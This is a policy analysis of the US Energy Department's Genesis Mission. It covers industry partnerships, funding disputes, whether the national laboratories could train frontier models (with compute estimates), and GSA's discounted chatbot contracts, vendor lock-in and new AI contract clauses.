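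The rule about private partners explains only a little of this participation. FedScoop reported that the July awards went mostly to small teams, which did not have to include a company. The awards totaled about $250 million, including $60 million for one project. The other 277 averaged just under $700,000, which is within the range for small teams. Most of the companies were probably included because the teams wanted them or thought reviewers would want them.

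Not all of the 157 companies are AI companies. The programme covers fusion, mining, chip design and nuclear reactors, and its partners come from those industries too. In October, for example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems won an award to build a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of its demonstration fusion device. The count shows how closely the programme involves private industry in general, but it is poor evidence of dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic, which can be involved in a project through the gateway without being members of the team.

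Idaho National Laboratory leads the largest project, the $60 million Prometheus. According to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), it aims to halve both the time needed to develop a reactor and the cost of running one. These targets are unusually clear for the programme, but a reactor takes years to design and license, so a result will not come soon.

On 8 October the Department of Energy announced 12 more awards for large teams, worth $159 million, and six for small ones. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the two rounds add up to. The two rounds total more than $400 million, exceeding the original $293 million call.

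Scientific results are much scarcer than projects. When the October awards came out, Gil said that the large teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the department's descriptions of their work are mostly about what they will build. Nvidia's blog post for the programme's first anniversary counted projects and proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). The first teams had been selected only four months before the anniversary, so the lack of discoveries is weak evidence about whether the approach works. The secretary's first annual report to the president, due on 24 November 2026, had to cover measurable scientific advances and the outcomes of partnerships with companies. If the government publishes it, outsiders will have better evidence of the programme's results than these counts.

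### The case for partnership

Gil's first argument is about speed. At a CSIS event in April 2026, he warned that China could overtake the United States in AI-enabled discovery, and that some strategic surprises might be impossible to recover from. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," he said. A government that accepts this has little reason to spend several years building what it can borrow from a company today.

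Gil also argues that the parts are more useful when connected. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), he describes an "internet of science" that links technology firms, universities and national laboratories. An AI model that can use a supercomputer and then book time at an X-ray source can do more than any of the three alone. But Gil does not want to rely on companies for everything. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), he says that the department needs a new generation of AI supercomputers, and that one way to judge the programme is by whether it creates frontier models tailored to science.

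IFP supports the partnerships on similar grounds, since companies have more computing, talent and money for AI than federal research does. But it adds the condition that the agreements should let publicly funded scientists use private resources and learn from company experts, "rather than simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry". People outside the consortium cannot yet tell whether it will meet this condition, because that depends on how much the laboratories' own staff learn and on who keeps the data.

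IFP's main criticism is that the programme lacks focus. It counts 26 challenges, from fusion to digitising old nuclear records, and notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal. It recommends choosing a handful and setting a numerical target for each. It also wants the department to decide whether its priority is solving these problems or building a platform for scientists in general. With so many goals, the department is more likely to take whatever the companies offer than it would be with a single goal, which would let it tell each company what it needed.

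### Who pays for Genesis

Most of the programme's money comes from existing funds. IFP traces it largely to the department's regular budget, including work the Office of Science already funded, and to research money that laboratories spend at their own discretion. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the NNSA. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build supercomputers. Before the July awards, the House had signalled that it would not provide this money, and the Senate was undecided.

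If the total budget stays level while Genesis grows, other spending has to shrink. Critics make two complaints about this, and the evidence for them differs.

First, the administration has proposed deep cuts to other science while promoting Genesis. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that the $293 million call was "a good thing to do" but worried about a 55% cut to an agency that had funded AI research for decades. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, was also enthusiastic about Genesis. But she objected to a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science for fiscal 2026, the termination of billions of dollars in grants and the firing of scientists, according to the American Institute of Physics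 (AIP).

The fiscal 2027 request also shows how Genesis could affect which research keeps its funding. AIP reported that, in biological and environmental research, the administration proposed to cut modelling of the Earth and its environment by 76% and to focus the remaining activities on "harnessing AI" and engaging with Genesis. Climate scientists might then have to turn their work into AI projects to keep their grants.

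These are proposals, though, and Congress has often refused them. It gave the NSF about as much in fiscal 2026 as in 2025.

The second complaint is that the department has moved money from existing research into Genesis without waiting for Congress to choose between them. In late 2025, Cho reported fears that a reorganisation would shrink the Office of Science, which has an $8.2 billion budget. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one anonymous observer told him. The most specific allegation appeared on a company's blog, which is weak evidence for such a claim. Almeida (2026) wrote there that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories had learned in March of budget cuts of about a third, although Congress had held the office's funding roughly steady.

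In a November 2026 interview, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has said publicly since the spring that science needs more funding overall. In June, he told Axios that Congress had to appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law to make Genesis permanent.

The platform awards and the March call total $613 million. If all $265 million from the 2025 law went towards them, about $350 million came from elsewhere, roughly 4% of one year's budget for the Office of Science. The effect would be minor if that money came evenly from all fields, but if it came from one or two, they could face cuts as deep as those Almeida describes. A table of what each field received before and after Genesis began, with relabelled projects marked, would do much to settle the dispute.

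## Whether the national laboratories could train their own leading models

The Genesis Mission relies on companies for its general-purpose models. The government could end that reliance if a national laboratory trained a frontier model. The laboratories already own some of the world's fastest computers and have been training language models since 2023, but none of their models has come close to the frontier. New machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge should make computing power much easier to get, but it will be harder to get the experience and unpublished methods that companies bring to a training run.

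### Public models before Genesis

In May 2023, Intel and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois announced a plan to train science models with up to a trillion parameters, a model's adjustable numbers. They would use Aurora, a supercomputer Intel was helping to install at Argonne. The project became known as AuroraGPT. Its team trained a version with 7 billion parameters on about 2 trillion tokens of text, which matched the smallest of the Llama 2 models Meta released in July 2023.

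Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. AuroraGPT, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 8.4×10²² operations (6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion). Leading companies were already using more than a hundred times as many to train their models.

The Energy Department proposed a much bigger plan in July 2024, called FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), to prepare its data for AI, build new computers and train models for science and national security. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise $2.4 billion a year for it over five years. Manchin noted at a Senate hearing on computing bills that the laboratories operated the world's two fastest supercomputers. Congress did not pass the FASST bill. Genesis has many of the same aims, but the 2025 budget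 law gave the department $265 million for AI, about 2% of the $12 billion the bill would have authorised over five years.

The National Science Foundation paid an outside institute to build models instead. In August 2025, the foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for a project led by Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle, to develop open models for science. Nvidia is providing about half of this in computers and software. In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, along with its training data and code. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and took about 10²⁴ operations to train.

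### The department's own open models

The first Genesis awards included $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). Argonne leads the consortium, which aims to build "self-improving" models for several fields of science and engineering. Another $40 million went to four laboratories for the American Science Cloud, which will distribute AI models and data. Some awards in that round came from competitions the department had opened in 2024, so not all were new efforts.

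Two start-ups have since agreed to supply the department with open-weight models. One of them, Reflection AI, announced in May 2026 that it would provide models to all 17 laboratories. MeriTalk's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), the laboratories will be able to customise the models for their own data, and Reflection will use the department's computers. At the time, Reflection had not released a frontier open-weight model but planned to do so later that year.

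The company's chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Axios, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." He has an open model to sell, and his claim is too strong. Scientists already use closed models, though they usually can't study or retrain them.

The other start-up, Arcee AI, is developing Genesis-Science-1 with the Department of Energy, which counts it as the first model of its own. It is also the first model in the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the department launched on 7 August 2026 (Department of Energy 2026). The initiative's page on the department's website lists Arcee as the only existing partner. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model of about a trillion parameters, which the company planned to release by the end of 2026.

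The Department of Energy wants open weights because laboratories may need to operate without "a permanent dependency on an external API", according to its *About Genesis-Science-1*. An external API here means a connection to a model on a company's servers.

Arcee, however, is doing most of the work to build the model. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will find the computing power, curate the data and carry out the training. The laboratories will supply scientific material, define research tasks and judge the results. They will be free to keep and adapt the finished model, but they may need Arcee or a similar company to build the next one.

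The schedule also limited how much the laboratories could contribute to the first version. Applications to supply data for the early stages of training closed on 14 August, and the chosen contributors had to deliver it by 28 August. Two weeks is enough time to hand over a dataset that is already cleaned and approved for release, but not to prepare data from decades of archived experiments.

Neither the department nor Arcee has announced a budget for Genesis-Science-1, but Arcee's previous large model, Trinity Large, gives some idea of the cost. It has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts that makes large models much cheaper to train. Arcee put the total cost at about $20 million, less than the department gave the models consortium. A laboratory could therefore afford to train a respectable open model, but Trinity Large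 was not a frontier model when it came out in January 2026.

### The machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced four large machines that could train AI models.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Main partners | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000, from AMD | AMD, HPE, Oracle | 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000, from Nvidia | Nvidia, Oracle | 2026 |
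| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000, from Nvidia | Nvidia, Oracle | 2027 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | Number not announced, from AMD | HPE, AMD | Delivery 2028, operation 2029 |

The size of Lux and the 2027 date for Solstice come from an interview with Darío Gil, the director of Genesis, in POWER's *The Genesis Mission*. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* lists training "new frontier models" among the uses of Equinox and Solstice. It also announces three smaller systems, two of them for running finished models.

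The department bought Summit outright, but it is acquiring most of the new machines differently. A department official explains in IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (2025), which reprints a Reuters story, that the department will host the computers, the companies will supply the machines and the capital, and both sides will share the computing power. Argonne's announcement also describes shared investment and computing. Solstice will support "industry investments and use cases", according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*, so companies can presumably use part of it for their own work.

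Only the price of the two Oak Ridge machines has been made public. AMD put the combined public and private investment in them at $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *AMD's AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025), but did not give the government's share. The price of Solstice can be roughly estimated from xAI's Colossus, whose 200,000 chips and other hardware cost about $7 billion. At the same price per chip, Solstice would cost about $3.5 billion, more than five times what the department spends on AI research in a year. The partnership is probably the only way the department could get a machine of that size so soon.

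The announcements do not specify who will own the shared machines or how the partners will divide computing time. The companies will probably own them, since they are paying for the hardware. If so, the laboratory could lose a machine when the agreement ends. The division of time matters just as much, because training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A laboratory could plan such a run if it had a right to half the chips, but not if it could use only those the company left idle.

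It is also unclear how the department chose its partners for the shared machines. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright calls Lux the first example of a "new commonsense approach" to partnerships, but mentions a competitive procurement only for Discovery. A laboratory that negotiates with only one company may get a machine sooner but on worse terms, because it usually has no second offer to bargain with.

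The government would still depend on chip makers if it trained its own models. In December 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, a free program that decides which jobs run on a supercomputer and when. More than 60% of the world's most powerful supercomputers use Slurm. A letter to Wright and the defence secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), warned that Nvidia could influence how well its competitors' chips perform in government machines. The letter does not report any harm so far, and Nvidia has said it will continue to distribute Slurm.

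### How long a training run would take

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

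The time needed for a run of this size depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that the run actually uses. Nvidia rates its Blackwell chips at about 2.2×10¹⁵ to 2.5×10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, depending on the version. AMD's rating for the chips in Lux is at the top of that range. Meta reported using about 40% of its chips' rated speed when it trained Llama 3.1 in 2024. With the lower chip speed, the calculation for Equinox is:

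10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 2.2×10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.14×10⁷ seconds, or about 130 days.

Solstice, with ten times as many chips, would need about 13 days.

The advertised speeds of these machines would give much shorter training times. Particle News' *Nvidia and Oracle join DOE to build Solstice and Equinox AI supercomputers* reports a combined 2,200 exaflops for the two Argonne systems, or 2.2×10²¹ operations a second. That is 2×10¹⁶ per chip, about nine times the 16-bit figure. It matches Nvidia's rating for 4-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips some calculations, which is mainly useful for running finished models.

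The other assumptions are less certain than the chip speed. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, and the best ones may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, finds it plausible that the company's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ operations, and uses 3×10²⁶ as an example. That figure is an outsider's guess, but a sensible one to test.

| Change to the calculation | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
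|---|---|---|
| None | 130 days | 13 days |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 66 days | 7 days |
| Only half of the chips available | 260 days | 26 days |
| 20% of rated speed used | 260 days | 26 days |
| 3×10²⁶ operations | 390 days | 39 days |
| Half the chips, 20% of rated speed and 3×10²⁶ operations | 4.3 years | 160 days |

Equinox could train a model of this size if most things went well. On Solstice, the run would take less than six months even under all three unfavourable assumptions. If the government still has no frontier model once Solstice is running, a shortage of chips will be a poor explanation, unless the companies keep most of its capacity for themselves.

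### What the calculation leaves out

Aurora shows why this arithmetic can mislead. It has 63,744 AI chips and has reached 11.6×10¹⁸ operations a second on a test that mixes low and high precision. At that speed it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days, yet the AuroraGPT run was less than a thousandth of that size. Aurora opened to the wider research community only in January 2025, years behind schedule, and most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips rather than the Intel chips Aurora uses. A 100-day run on the whole machine would also take more than a quarter of the year from its many other users, whose simulations range from aircraft to cancer drugs.

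A large training run also has to recover from frequent interruptions. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on all of Solstice would stop about every half hour. Engineers deal with this by saving the model's state often and restarting quickly, which requires specialized software and practice in using it. The laboratories have some of this experience. In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers ran short tests of training a trillion-parameter model on Frontier and reached about 32% of the chips' rated speed.

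The final training run is also only a small part of what an AI company spends on computing for research. Before that run, the company tries out ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found evidence for this in the stock-market filings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI points out that the imbalance is smaller when measured in computing operations rather than spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

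The 130-day run uses about 32 million chip-hours. If renting one chip costs $3 an hour, the run would cost about $95 million, three times the models consortium's award. According to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025. That would pay for more than 40 such runs and is about as much as the whole federal government spent on AI research that fiscal year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, though this includes computing to serve its customers.

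Scientists publish many of the lessons from failed experiments, so a laboratory would not have to repeat them all. But companies keep their best methods secret, and these methods are a large part of why 10²⁶ operations now produce such capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credited much of the recent improvement in models to better algorithms. He also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. If a laboratory's methods needed five times as many operations to reach the same capability, the training run would take almost two years on Equinox and about 66 days on Solstice. Solstice could compensate for moderately less efficient methods, but the laboratory would have less computing left for experiments to improve them.

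Some of that know-how concerns reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show how much this stage can matter. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but then scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The companies measure text prediction on different data, and the evaluation settings behind the index scores varied, so small differences don't mean much. Still, a laboratory that could do only the first stage would clearly have much of the work of training a leading model left to do.

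Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of tasks with answers that a program or an expert can check. The laboratories could do well at this because they have simulation programs that can test a model's proposals and scientists who know which results to trust. Their archived data would also help once it is clean, and Zhang reports that cleaning it was the main purpose of the $150 million that Congress gave the department for science models in 2025. A general-purpose model would also need a huge amount of ordinary text and code, where the laboratories have no advantage.

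Serving users is expensive for companies but could be cheap for a laboratory. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on it in 2025, but a government model might have only the laboratories' 40,000 or so scientists as users. If each of them generated a million tokens a day with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the work would occupy about 420 Blackwell chips. This assumes about two operations per parameter for each token and chips running at 10% of their rated speed. If the scientists used AI agents that generated 20 times as much text, they would need about 8,400 chips, which is most of Equinox.

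The laboratory would also need people who have trained large models before, and AI companies pay them much more than a laboratory can. It would have to repeat the whole effort every year or so to keep up.

### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland has already trained a large model on a public supercomputer with researchers at public institutions. In September 2025 the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

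Training the larger model took about 6.3×10²⁴ operations by the usual rule, 75 times as many as AuroraGPT but only 6% of 10²⁶. The team estimated that repeating the training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions. That implies the run would use about 20% of the chips' rated speed, half the share assumed for Equinox.

Two older tests allow a comparison with companies' models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and GSM8K has school-level mathematics problems in words.

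| Model | Released | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 84% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 90% | Not reported |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | About 70% | About 78% |

The developers produced these scores themselves and did not all ask the questions in the same way, so differences of a few points mean little. But Apertus clearly falls between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which puts it at least two and a half years behind the leading models. The gap was probably larger, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 a month before Apertus, and the best models were already scoring so well on these tests that companies were reporting harder ones instead.

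Llama 3.1 70B is the most useful comparison because it has the same number of parameters as Apertus and was trained on about the same amount of text. Apertus still scored about 14 points lower on MMLU, so a lack of computing in the main training run can't explain the gap. Part of the gap came from the Swiss team's choices about training data. The team left out text from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it, even if the request came after the team had collected the text. About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English, which improves the model for speakers of languages such as Romansh more than it raises scores on an English test. Meta also had more experience with the later stages of training.

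Apertus therefore shows that public institutions can carry out a fairly large training run and publish a usable model. It is weaker evidence of whether they could reach the frontier, because the Swiss team had other priorities and far less computing power than Solstice would provide. An American laboratory that aimed only for the highest scores would probably do better, but the gap between Apertus and Llama suggests that it would still get less from the same computing power than an experienced company would.

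### Leading in science models

Gil told POWER that the Energy Department's new machines would train surrogate models and customise companies' frontier models for science, a narrower goal than training a rival to Claude or GPT.

A surrogate model is a neural network that imitates a slow simulation. Scientists train it on the results of many simulation runs, then use it to predict the results for new cases. Gil says surrogates in fusion research can be thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the simulations. Brookhaven National Laboratory is building a surrogate called Grid FM for electricity networks. One study of the Texas grid would require more than 10 billion simulations to cover every combination of more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 equipment failures, 10 daily patterns of demand and 288 five-minute intervals. Gil expects Grid FM to reduce the work from 20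 years to two months.

The laboratories can lead in surrogate models without matching the AI companies' spending. They wrote many of the simulation programs and have the experimental data to check them, and the networks can be small. A surrogate's main weakness is that it can fail badly on cases unlike its training data, so scientists still have to run the original simulation on the designs they care about most.

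If no company will let a laboratory customise its frontier model, the laboratory can start from an open-weight one. This is awkward in the United States because many of the best open models are Chinese. Arcee AI praises DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and acknowledges that American developers were making few capable open models. Further training on scientific data can make a model much better at chemistry, but most of its general ability to reason and write code comes from the original model. If Genesis-Science-1 starts well behind the frontier, scientists may use it only for the specialised tasks it was trained on and keep using the companies' models for everything else.

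## Cheap chatbots for every agency and the contract terms that followed

Government scientists can also get the companies' models through ordinary office purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through. Under its OneGov initiative, the GSA deals directly with technology suppliers on behalf of the whole government, hoping to get better prices.

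In August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its main catalogue, then offered all three through OneGov for $1 or less. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google charged $0.47 per agency and had already cut the price of its Workspace office software by 71%, as Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* reported. In September xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42 for 18 months, which GSA (2025) called its lowest price and longest term to date.

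The current offers come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's new name for AI.)

| Supplier | First price per agency | That price ends | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 30 September 2026 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 31 October 2026, after an extension | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
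| Google | $0.47 | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not listed |
| xAI | $0.42 | March 2027 | Not listed |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $0.25 | March 2027 | Not listed |

Some reports give the old Claude price as $1 per user, but either way it was far below the normal price.

A month before the first three deals were due to expire, agencies still had no public plan for what would follow. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Google's distributor told customers they would have to renew at a per-user price. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and the new price would depend on the number of users. Anthropic's page gave only the date access would end.

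GSA says the AI deals have saved $1.4 billion and given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, figures it published with the new OpenAI agreement (GSA 2026). The saving comes to about $400 per employee, presumably measured against list prices. Agencies probably wouldn't have bought that many licences at those prices, in which case the real saving is smaller.

### Paying by the token

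OpenAI's new agreement has no access fee and no minimum order. The company is also waiving its licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). Agencies pay only for the tokens they use, which suits an agency whose staff rarely open the chatbot.

The bill is harder to predict, however. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users who each use 2 million tokens a month, at a list price of $10 per million. With the 50% discount, it pays $100,000 a month. If 500 of those users start running AI agents that need 20 times as many tokens, the bill rises to $195,000. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that analysts at Forrester warn about this kind of concentrated use, and that Gartner complains that suppliers do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens.

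A percentage discount also gives little protection if the company raises its list price. The OpenAI agreement includes "most-favored pricing protections", according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's documents. Such terms normally stop a supplier from giving comparable customers a better price, but they don't stop it from charging everyone more. The agreement also requires OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and savings, and includes a progress check after one year. GSA should therefore enter its next negotiation knowing much more about what agencies use.

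### How a low first price can lock an agency in

When a chatbot costs $1, an agency has little reason to compare products or work out what it would pay for one at full price. It can give the chatbot to everyone and decide later. Meanwhile, employees save their projects in it and learn which prompts work, and the IT department connects it to document stores. All of this makes it harder to switch to another product, which usually already involves work such as rewriting software and getting new security approvals.

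Switching chatbots can be expensive even if the only obstacle is habit. If each of 10,000 employees needs five hours to move their projects and learn a new chatbot, and an hour of their time costs $80, the switch costs $4 million. An agency that plans two years ahead would then keep its current chatbot unless the rival was worth at least $2 million a year more, or $200 per employee. That is more than the $180 a year that OpenAI's licence would cost per employee.

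In a March 2026 paper, Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argued that the OneGov deals may not technically tie agencies to one product, but that "behavioral lock-in" already exists. Federal purchasing rules include a warning about suppliers that enter with a price below cost, because the buyer may have little leverage later. She advised agencies to secure good terms during the promotion, since "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

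GSA replies that the deals let agencies try the technology before a long procurement, and that having several suppliers maintains competition. An agency could have tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a total of $2.89. Staff who already know two chatbots can switch between them easily. GSA also runs USAi, a platform for testing different companies' models, though it now charges a fee plus the cost of usage. Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, added that agencies lose bargaining power when they buy separately.

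### Evidence on lock-in and competition

The 2026 prices mostly support GSA's position. OpenAI and Anthropic still offer large discounts, and neither requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can leave without paying a penalty. Google kept its $0.47 price after both had moved to charging by the token. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported the second extension in November. An agency with a rising ChatGPT bill could therefore move to Gemini for almost nothing, at least until the end of February, though its Google bill might then rise too.

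The best evidence of lock-in comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHS gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025 under the $1 deal. In October 2026, it announced plans to buy Claude services without competition (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). HHS argued in the official notice that only Claude could meet the need, because "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". The listed functions included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, which every major chatbot offers.

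Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She paraphrased its reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going". HHS had already worked without Claude for a time, having switched it off after President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. The award is meant to be temporary, though, and HHS plans a competition that could give contracts to more than one supplier.

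Other agencies found it easier to switch under the same order. About 100 engineers at the Treasury were using Anthropic's products for coding, and a spokesman said their move to alternatives had "proceeded easily" (FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). The State Department had built its StateChat assistant on several companies' models, so it could remove Claude and keep the assistant. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini.

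These cases show that agencies can switch suppliers when ordered to, but not that they would do so to save money. The Treasury secretary had publicly announced the change, so the department had a reason to make the switch sound easy in its account. Even so, the cases suggest that lock-in depends heavily on how an agency sets up its tools. StateChat's users could keep the same assistant when the model changed, while HHS staff who used Claude directly would have had to learn another product. Suppliers are still competing on price, but that does not help much if an agency decides in advance that only its current supplier is acceptable.

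### What science agencies do with the tools

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. In the 2025 inventories, the science agencies' uses of Claude were mostly office work and coding:

- NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was testing a chatbot for editing documents and explaining code.
- NASA's Langley Research Center planned one to help staff process sensitive but unclassified information.
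- The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory was testing Claude for coding and other tasks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

FedScoop identified no use of Claude specific to NIH or to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which studies weather, oceans and climate. But NIH staff presumably got access when HHS gave Claude to its whole workforce. The Commerce Department, NOAA's parent, reported that its trade agency used Claude to write analytical reports and make data visualisations.

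The inventories are a poor guide to how much scientists depend on AI companies because they leave out most research and development. NASA's inventory should include a chatbot that edits memos, for example, but may omit a model that helps an astronomer analyse telescope data. The inventories also exclude national security uses and everything in the Defense Department.

Purchases through other companies make it even harder to tell which models agencies use. Anthropic sells access to its models through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Palantir, which already had federal customers and security approvals. An agency may list the cloud provider or the finished product without mentioning the model inside it. The Department of Veterans Affairs was unusually open when it listed a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI and explained that the tool used Claude through Amazon's cloud.

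About half of the 20 inventories FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which FedScoop considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite the department's 100 engineers. An agency that doesn't record which models its tools use will find it hard to estimate how losing a supplier would affect it.

### Rules to protect the buyer

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Under M-25-22, agencies are to guard against being locked in to one supplier by including contract terms on transparent pricing, sharing knowledge, and moving data and models to another supplier. Suppliers also may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. These rules applied to new solicitations from about October 2025,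 after the first OneGov deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had been made.

GSA then tried to turn such principles into a standard contract clause. It circulated drafts in January, March and June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The March draft covered AI that contractors used for their own work on federal contracts as well as AI they supplied to the government, according to JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). Companies objected strongly. The June draft protected their trade secrets and existing intellectual property, and gave them a chance to fix problems before an agency could end a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

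GSA issued the final text at the end of September, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several changes from the June draft.

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
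|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on building in partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Subcontractors' duties | Depend on their role | Apply only if they handle government data |

**Data ownership.** According to PubKGroup, the June draft gave the government ownership of its data and of anything a supplier custom-built for it, and banned suppliers from using the data for training or other commercial purposes. The final clause makes it clearer that suppliers keep material they developed independently of the contract. It also defines "government usage context", meaning records of an agency's use that reveal how it works or what it is doing. The definition includes records that are revealing only when combined.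 For example, a few thousand questions from the same laboratory could show what it is studying, even though a single question about a virus may reveal very little.

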